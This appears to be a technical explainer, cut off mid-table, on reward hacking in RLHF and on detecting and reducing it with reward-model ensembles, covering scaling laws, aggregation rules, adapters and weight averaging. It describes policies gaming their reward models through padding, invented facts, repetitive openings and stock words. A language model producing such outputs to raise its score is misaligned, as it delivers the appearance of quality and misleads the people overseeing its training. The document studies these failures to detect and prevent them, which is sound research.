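# Detecting reward-gaming outputs in RLHF with reward-model ensembles and adversarial scoring

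## How a language model comes to game its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer to a prompt. The language model, or policy, then trains to earn a high score. This score is a proxy reward because it stands in for real quality, which is impractical to measure on every answer. The score contains errors, and the policy can raise its proxy reward by exploiting them instead of answering better, which researchers call reward hacking. A single response with a high proxy reward and low real quality is a reward-gaming output, or exploit.

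For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can verify, such as unit tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models built on preferences are still useful where no program can check the answer. Their two cases are clinical counselling and creative writing.

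### From preference pairs to a score

Each item of training data holds a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The reward model r gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs. This loss is close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as that response falls further behind.

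The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 3 can mean different things for different prompts or reward models. On a benchmark of Reddit summaries, the paper's reward models, which had 220 million to 3 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on only about 66 to 71% of held-out pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators usually agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time.

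### Optimising the policy against the score

The standard RLHF objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the starting policy π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that were rare before training. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers use the KL divergence to gauge optimisation strength, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy to raise the proxy reward. The weight β sets how much the training objective subtracts from the reward for each nat.

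The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution to this objective, in which the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If two responses have equal real quality and equal starting probability, but the reward model overrates one of them by δ, the optimal policy makes the overrated response e^(δ/β) times as likely as the other. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a modest scoring error can dominate the output. The KL term does not depend on which scores are wrong, so raising β limits genuine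 improvements along with exploits.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler procedure that applies the same pressure without changing the policy's weights. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the reward model overrates a certain type of response, a larger n makes it more likely that a response of that type is drawn and selected.

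The optimisation strength follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If all possible responses are ranked by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from the uniform density is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues tried, this is about 8.4 nats. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats and doubles the computation. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took them roughly 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

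Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which papers often state as an equality, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error comes from drawing the same response more than once, and it stays small as long as n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but very short ones may not, in which case the formula overstates how far selection has moved the output distribution.

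### The gold-reward-model experiment

Until 2022 the evidence that too much optimisation does harm was mostly anecdotal, because tracking real quality through a training run takes a very large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and, mostly without a KL penalty, PPO. They recorded the gold score throughout but did not use it in the optimisation.

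The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The stretch in which the two part ways is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the gold score of the starting policy to zero, they found that two simple curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held on a new run up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons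 hardly beat chance.

The reason the gold score falls instead of levelling off matters for detection. Gao and colleagues mainly blame out-of-distribution failure, in which optimisation moves the responses away from the kind the reward model was trained on, and its rules of thumb stop working. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. They had seen policies write very long answers in this way in other experiments. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy reward would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, selecting on it would waste some effort on noise, but the expected gold score would still rise with every increase in the proxy.

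"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports two findings that limit the use of KL divergence to measure optimization. PPO produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for comparable changes in reward, so the measure is suitable for comparing runs of the same method but not runs of different methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, though the paper cautions that this result may depend on the settings used.

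An obvious weakness of this design is that it uses a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model's labels were free of noise, and the proxies shared its architecture. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They saw the same pattern, although overoptimisation in best-of-n was hard to observe without the added noise. They also found that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs, the usual check on its quality, did not predict whether it would be overoptimised. In one set of five, the reward model with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

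Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey later work and extend the result. They report the same decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, in some cases before the first pass through the data was complete. They also cite a theoretical result that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods like best-of-n. Their explanation, the "proxy compression hypothesis", is that a single score compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so good and bad responses can get the same score, and optimisation then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis helps to sort the known cases but doesn't predict when a particular run will start to decline. They also call the decline a "structural guarantee", which seems too strong for the experiments,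 since at least one of Coste and colleagues' reward models showed no decline in the range their budget allowed them to test.

### What an exploit looks like

In one of their tests, Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model first gives the right answer, Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. It then invents two commuter rail lines and repeatedly states that the airport is "a major hub for a variety of airlines". Coste and colleagues interpret this as a policy that has learned to write long answers regardless of content, which earns a good proxy reward but a poor gold score.

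Eisenstein and colleagues show a real reply from a dialogue assistant that is long but never answers the question. Every reward model in the ensemble scored it positively, so comparing their scores would not have flagged it. Longer replies often score higher because human raters often mistake length for thoroughness, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same association.

Other exploits are visible only across many responses. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on the reward model alone. In the counselling run, the average score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, while the proxy reward kept rising. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the creative writing run, nearly all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reviewer reading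 one reply at a time could pass every reply that starts with "Okay", since that opening is not a fault in itself.

### Three jobs that papers often merge

A defence can try to flag individual responses. It gives each answer a suspicion score based on the prompt and the answer, and an operator can use the score to discard the answer or send it to a person for review. The fair test is whether exploits get higher scores than genuine answers.

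A defence can also warn that a training run has gone wrong. It takes a batch of responses or a checkpoint of the policy, and should raise an alarm close to when real quality starts to drop. The alarm need not identify a single bad response, and in the "Okay" case it hardly could. The KL divergence is the default signal, but a weak one. Wang and colleagues explain that it adds up every change in the output regardless of direction, so a trick such as a flattering tone can raise the reward a lot while barely changing the total.

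Reducing the damage is a separate task, in which a developer changes the reward or the training procedure, for instance by subtracting a penalty when the members of an ensemble (several reward models that score the same response) disagree. These methods are judged by the real quality of the finished policy, so one can succeed without being able to tell an exploit from a good answer. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty only made the policy change more slowly, but this could look like protection when policies were compared at a fixed number of training steps. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, within one training method, avoids this mistake.

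A method that does one job well may not do the others well. A detector that sorts a fixed set of responses well may stop working once its output becomes part of the reward, because the policy then trains against the detector as well. Even so, the same technique is often listed under two jobs. Wang and colleagues' survey lists a method that compresses the reward model's internal representation as a way both to detect hacking and to prevent it, but evidence that the method does one does not show that it does the other.

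### Error rates, and who decides what counts as an exploit

A detector that flags individual responses gives each one a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold the operator picks. A false alarm is a genuine response that scores above the threshold, and a miss is an exploit that scores below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The AUC (area under the curve that plots exploits caught against false alarms) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine response, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't reflect how rare exploits are, which can determine whether a detector is useful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are exploits, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of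 5%. It flags 80 exploits and 495 genuine responses, so about six in seven flags are wrong.

Measuring any of these rates requires sorting the responses into exploits and genuine answers. The proxy reward cannot be used for this, because exploits have high proxy rewards by definition. Another reward model trained on the same preferences is not much safer. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their trained policies with both a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, and PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 compared each response with one from the starting policy, in both orders and with eight samples per order, and the majority decided. Its judgments revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. The larger reward model had overstated the policies'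 quality, presumably because it shared some of the errors that they were exploiting.

An independent measure can still be wrong. PaLM 2 is also a stand-in for human readers. A gold reward model gives an exact answer in every case only because its scores are defined as the truth, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. The choice of test responses also matters. Wang and colleagues warn against fixed collections of known exploits, because developers would tune detectors to those exploits and miss new ones. A high AUC on such a collection is evidence only about the exploits in it, which came from particular policies at a particular optimisation strength.

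## How an ensemble of reward models is built and its scores combined

An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several, usually three to ten, that all score the same response. The members learn from the same kind of preference data but make partly different errors, so a response that exploits one member's mistake may get an ordinary score from the rest. After training the members, a developer puts their scores on a common scale and combines them. The combined score can replace the proxy reward in training. The spread of the scores, which researchers call disagreement, can serve as a suspicion score for the response.

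The simplest way to build an ensemble is to change only the random seed between members. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The seed determined the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the final layer, which converts the network's output into a score. The final gold score improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly at all from four to five.

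### Putting the scores on a common scale

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so each ensemble member can learn a different constant C(x) for a prompt x. This does not affect how a single reward model ranks responses to that prompt, but it can distort comparisons between members' scores.

Suppose five members score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and answer B gets 5.0, 1.0, 0.5, 4.5 and 1.0. The members agree about A and disagree about B. Subtracting 10 from all of the first member's scores for this prompt changes none of its predicted preferences, but its scores become −8.0 for A and −5.0 for B. A's lowest score was higher than B's (1.8 against 0.5) and is now lower (−8.0 against −5.0). The variance of A's scores rises from 0.02 to 16.02, while B's rises only from 3.74 to 9.34, so the members now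 seem to disagree more about A than about B. Only the difference between the average scores stays the same, because both averages fall by 2.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a penalty to the loss for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01.

The paper prints the second term with a plus sign in an objective that it maximises, which would reward large sums, so the sign is presumably a mistake. Adding a constant c to both scores changes their sum by 2c but leaves their difference the same. The penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero, which is possible at any difference, so it fixes the constant without pulling the preferred and rejected scores together. For every member, a score of zero then roughly marks the midpoint of a typical training pair for that prompt. Members may still place the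 midpoint differently on prompts unlike the training prompts.

Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, don't have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues combine these models without adjustment.

The spread of scores can also differ between members, and a common remedy is to standardise each member's scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) runs the starting model over all the training prompts to estimate the mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ of each reward model's scores. It then normalises the rewards during training, which usually means replacing each score r with (r − mᵢ)/sᵢ. The paper does this to compare training runs that use different reward models, but the same step works for the members of an ensemble. It removes one overall offset and one scale factor per member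 but leaves any constants that vary from prompt to prompt, so a developer who standardises scores still needs the penalty in the loss.

Another option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and subtract each member's average score from its individual scores, which removes the constant exactly. Each resulting score measures a response only relative to the others. If the policy has learned to use the same exploit in every response, the subtraction also removes the members' disagreement about it.

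### Rules for combining the scores

Write r₁, …, r_k for the members' scores of one response and r̄ for their average. The common rules are:

- mean: r̄ = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ
- median: the middle score, once the scores are in order
- minimum, or worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- mean with a variance penalty: r̄ − λ · s², where s² = (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²
- mean with a standard-deviation penalty: r̄ − λ · s

Adding a third answer to the earlier example shows how they behave. Answer C is bad and scores 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0.

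| Answer | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The mean ranks B above A because two very high scores outweigh three low ones. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, since a policy can still exploit one faulty member. The median of five is safe if no more than two members overrate the response, while the minimum needs only one member to score it correctly and has no weight to tune. But the minimum gives an excellent answer a low score if even one member wrongly marks it down.

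The minimum also gets stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. The strictness of a penalty on the standard deviation depends mainly on λ rather than on ensemble size.

The choice of λ can decide the ranking. With the variance penalty, A overtakes B once λ exceeds about 0.11. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in a PPO run where they tracked the variance. At 0.1, B would still lead by 2.03 to 2.00. They report that most reasonable weights worked about equally well in their experiments, but a weight that suits one ensemble may not suit another, because variance grows with the square of the scale. If every member doubled its scores, a weight of 0.1 would put A ahead by 3.99 to 3.30. Penalizing the standard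 deviation instead avoids this, because it grows in proportion to the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract one standard deviation. For a small ensemble, the variance's divisor also matters. Dividing by k − 1 instead of k would lower B's score in the fourth column of the table from 0.53 to 0.06.

In practice, the rules have differed less than this example suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, median, minimum and standard-deviation rules in a best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries, using their largest and most varied ensemble. The win rates were within two percentage points of each other, with the mean highest.

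Every rule ranks C above both of the other answers. Suppose that each member's score is the true quality plus an error b that all members share and an error of its own, which is independent of the others and has variance v. The expected squared error of the average is b² + v/k, and adding members shrinks only the second term. The expected variance among the scores is v(k − 1)/k, which does not depend on b. For C, b is large and v is tiny, so averaging barely reduces the error and the penalty is close to zero.

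*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal argument for the mean rule. It proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from training against the proxy carry over to the true reward. It then derives how fast the average converges when the members come from separate training runs. In the terms above, this convergence result describes how v/k shrinks as members are added. If all the runs share b, the average still contains it, however many members there are.

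### From spread to flag

To flag individual responses, a developer needs to know how much disagreement is normal. One way is to score a reference set of responses, such as answers from the starting policy, and compute the mean m and standard deviation q of their disagreement s. A new response then gets a z-score, and the detector flags it if the z-score exceeds a threshold τ:

z = (s − m)/q, flag if z > τ.

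Suppose the standard deviation of the members' scores averages 0.5 over the reference set, with q = 0.4. With τ = 2, the detector flags any response whose scores have a standard deviation above 1.3. It flags B, which has a standard deviation of 1.93 and a z-score of 3.6. A has a z-score of −0.9. C, the bad answer, has the lowest z-score, −1.1, so a reviewer who checked the responses from most to least suspect would reach it last.

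Setting the threshold from the reference set is safer than assuming a normal distribution, because disagreement cannot fall below zero and can have a long upper tail. Under a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2.3% of the reference responses. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference responses gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on responses of that kind, though the rate may change during training as the genuine answers change. Converting to z-scores with the same m and q for every response leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

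*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar adjustment in a penalty. It subtracts β₂ · (s − s̄) from the reward, where s̄ is the average disagreement over all the responses seen so far in training, so a response with average disagreement receives no penalty. The paper sets no cut-off for flagging. If a flag were based on this moving average, a policy that drifted slowly towards answers the reward models disagree on would raise the average, and the flag would stop triggering. A fixed reference set avoids this problem.

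### Where the members' differences come from

An ensemble works better the less its members' errors overlap, so the members need to differ in ways that affect which errors they make. Changing the random seed for the final preference training takes the least compute of the methods that keep complete, separate reward models. This produces a finetune ensemble, whose members all start from the same pretrained network and may inherit the same weaknesses.

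The reward models in a pretrain ensemble come from separate pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. Each version had its own random seed, which determined the network's starting values and which part of the pretraining text it saw. They then trained each version on preferences five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied among the 25, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on the two tasks with preference data, but their choices varied much more. When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

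The drawback of a pretrain ensemble is that pretraining takes far more compute than learning from preferences. Coste and colleagues present the finetune ensemble as attractive partly because it needs only copies of an existing model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained networks, so others can build a pretrain ensemble without pretraining their own models if a T5 model of at most 3 billion parameters is good enough for them.

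Members can also train on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues that split a preference dataset into two parts with no overlap and trained a reward model on each. One reward model trained the policy and the other measured the result. Eisenstein and colleagues say this setup may have hidden some of the reward hacking because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. A less drastic method is the bootstrap, which draws a random sample with replacement from the full dataset for each member. A sample as large as the original contains about 63% of the distinct pairs, some repeated.

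*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used a bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty to choose which pairs people should label next. This did no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' actual errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members' similarity, since all of them started from the same language model. Splitting the data also leaves each member with fewer distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data raises validation loss and worsens performance.

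### Several heads on one network

A full ensemble of k reward models needs k times the memory of one model. Each response must pass through all k networks, and PPO scores new responses at every step. The most efficient way to get several scores is to share one network and duplicate only the final layer, or head. For a prompt x and response y, the shared network produces a list of numbers f(x, y), and head i computes the score rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y) with its own weights wᵢ. One pass through the network produces all k scores.

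*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model with three heads to an ensemble of three separate reward models. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores as the reward. The proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Policies trained against the two ensembles reached similar gold scores, averaged over three seeds. The three-headed model needed less memory and one pass through the preference data, while each separate model was trained for three passes.

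Ahmed and colleagues used only three members, saying earlier work had found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three members and four, so the full ensemble in the comparison may have been weaker than it could have been. The result also comes from a single dataset of mostly factual instructions.

The saving is larger with more heads. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built a ten-head ensemble from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. They first trained one complete reward model, then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable weights. The ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten separate models would take about 90. On four A40 GPUs, training the complete model took 51 hours and training the heads took 7.

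Banerjee and colleagues describe their ten models as independently trained, but only the heads were. The variance of the ten scores for preferred responses averaged above 4 in each of four benchmark datasets. Because this variance could have come from each model adding a different constant C(x) to its scores, they also measured the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where any such constant cancels. That variance was still substantial.

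That check rules out constant offsets but not differences in scale. If two heads agreed on every ranking but one gave scores twice as large, the differences between their scores would vary too. Much of the spread may also be left over from the heads' random starting weights. With the network frozen, each head solves the same kind of problem as a logistic regression, which has no separate local optima for different heads to settle in, and training lasted only half a pass through the data. Disagreement left over from the starting weights would be little help in finding where the reward model is wrong.

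Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to weight the KL penalty instead of subtracting it from the score. The ordinary objective in their experiments is r̄ − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Theirs multiplies the logarithm by the variance of the ten scores, so making a response more likely is penalised more when its scores vary more. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each objective and judged them with a larger reward model. With the ordinary objective, 29% of the policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 5% with the weighted one. Average quality did not differ significantly.

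The comparison has a confounder. If the variances on GPT-2's outputs were as large as on the benchmarks, the weighting also made the KL penalty more than four times as strong on average. A uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced the number of bad runs too. The weighting also does badly on answers like C, the exploit that every member overrates. With the sample variance they use, which divides by k − 1, the penalty is 4.7 per nat for moving towards B but only 0.005 per nat for moving towards C.

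A reward head can only reweight the features that the shared network computes. If the network represents a long, evasive answer in the same way as a thorough one, no choice of weights will give them different scores.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter changes the inside of the network while adding relatively few weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps an original d × d weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has about 66,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each ensemble member has its own adapters, and all members share W.

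Zhai and colleagues built ensembles of five in this way and found that the members came out too similar. This is likely with the standard starting values, which set B to zero, so each adapted layer begins with the same output in every member. They added a training term that pushes the A matrices apart. It stacks the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The nuclear norm is a substitute for the rank, which counts the independent rows but is impractical to optimise directly. Dividing by the Frobenius norm keeps training from raising the term by making the weights larger. If each member's rows are orthogonal and of equal length, the ratio is √r for five identical members and √(5r) for five independent ones.

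On human preferences about dialogue, a single fully trained 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with 68.5% of the test labels, compared with 71.0% for the plain adapter ensemble and 72.0% for the ensemble with the extra term. On a summarisation task with a much smaller model, the extra term made no difference to accuracy. Its effect on disagreement between ensemble members was clearer. Disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas without the term it rose steeply early in policy training and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimised ones.

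The term does not guarantee different scores, because it acts on weights, and different weights can produce the same scores. Zhai and colleagues also apply the preference loss to the average of the five scores, so the loss does not require each member to predict preferences well on its own. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from members' errors that cancel out in the average.

Their ensemble trained 1.25% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.53% in the smaller one. Computing the nuclear norm adds training time. At scoring time, the adapters mainly save memory. Each adapter changes the activations inside the network, so the response has to pass through the network once per ensemble member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. This is consistent with their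 designs, since only adapters can change what the network computes about a response.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the cost at scoring time altogether. They train several reward models on preferences and then average their weights, parameter by parameter, into one network:

r(x, y) = r(x, y; θ̄), where θ̄ = (1/k) · Σ θᵢ.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. *WARM* cites a finding that networks trained further from the same pretrained model remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that networks on the straight line between two sets of trained weights perform about as well as those at its ends. Weight averaging depends on this property, so its members must share a pretraining run. It therefore cannot use differences in pretraining, the source of variety that made the largest difference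 to Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. They note that adapters, as researchers have used them so far, have the same limitation because they all modify one pretrained network.

When the members' weights are close together, the averaged network's score is approximately the average of their scores, much as under the mean rule, so answer C would still get about 4.0. Training takes as much compute as for a full finetune ensemble, but scoring takes only as much as for one reward model.

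The averaged network gives a single score, so it cannot support the minimum, the median, a variance penalty or a z-score flag, which all need the members' separate scores. It would give B roughly 2.4, without showing that three of the five members had scored it at 1.0 or below. Some methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, but measuring how much the members disagree requires scores from the original members. A developer could train the policy against the averaged network and keep the members to check a sample of the policy's responses, so that the full ensemble runs only on that sample.

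## What ensembles gained in training, and the gaming they missed

Two studies from 2023 trained language models against reward-model ensembles. Coste and colleagues concluded that a cautious rule for combining the scores practically eliminates overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but miss the exploits that all members reward. Both studies used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. Recent experiments, in which most of the judges are larger, mostly support Eisenstein and colleagues' more pessimistic conclusion.

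### Gains against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. They used a gold reward model as a stand-in for real quality. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores (the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty) with the average result of optimising against each proxy alone.

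In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with 25% of the labels flipped. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used the minimum score or the variance penalty, but it did decline when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy.

Win rates are easier to interpret than these percentages, because a gold score has no natural zero. In the noisy best-of-n runs, the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer on about 58% of prompts. This held for all three rules for combining scores, even the mean, which had overoptimised. With larger proxy reward models (1.3 billion parameters), the win rates rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

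The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up markedly worse. The policy could therefore move further from its starting point with the ensemble before quality suffered.

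The spread of the members' scores helps to explain this. When the policy trained on noisy proxies with the mean rule, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. Under the mean rule, the policy drifted towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty limited this drift.

Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01 and saw no decline in performance. They suggest that performance would stay close to its best however far the optimisation went. That seems too strong, because with a fixed KL weight the training objective has a fixed optimum, and extra steps only bring the policy closer to it. Lowering the weight is the harder test, and with no KL penalty the cautious rules did not fully prevent overoptimisation.

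Their sample outputs also look less reassuring than the gold scores. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with the variance penalty avoids the endless repetition of the policy trained on a single reward model, but it places Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the same policy compares it to a library and then says four times that users can "access the data quickly and easily". The factual error may just reflect a weak policy, but the repetition looks like a milder form of the padding that the ensemble was supposed to prevent.

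### Smaller gains with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarising news articles, they trained the models to assess whether a summary was consistent with its source. They compared pretrain ensembles with finetune ensembles, each with five members.

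The experiment on Reddit summaries used best-of-64 sampling and compared the selected summary with one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the selected summary won 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of five scores. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The pretrain ensemble was still significantly ahead when the evaluator was PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences. On dialogue, both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models in PaLM 2's evaluation, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

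Separate pretraining runs help because reward models that share a run overrate many of the same summaries. When one reward model was used to select the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and those from different runs gave them 2.35. The apparent gain was therefore about a tenth smaller when measured by models from the same run, and about a quarter smaller when measured by models from different runs.

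The size of each reward model mattered more than the number of models on this task. A single 3-billion-parameter model (85.3%) did slightly better than a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (85.0%), even though the ensemble has more parameters in total. A single 770-million-parameter model also beat a pretrain ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, by 79.2% to 72.1%. The dialogue results were mixed, and there the ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did better than the single 3-billion-parameter model. A developer with a fixed scoring budget can't assume that five small reward models are better than one large one, though an ensemble of large models did best of all.

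Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and reward hacking became visible in the evaluator's scores. The table gives these scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean rule. A lower KL weight allows stronger optimisation.

| KL weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
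| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

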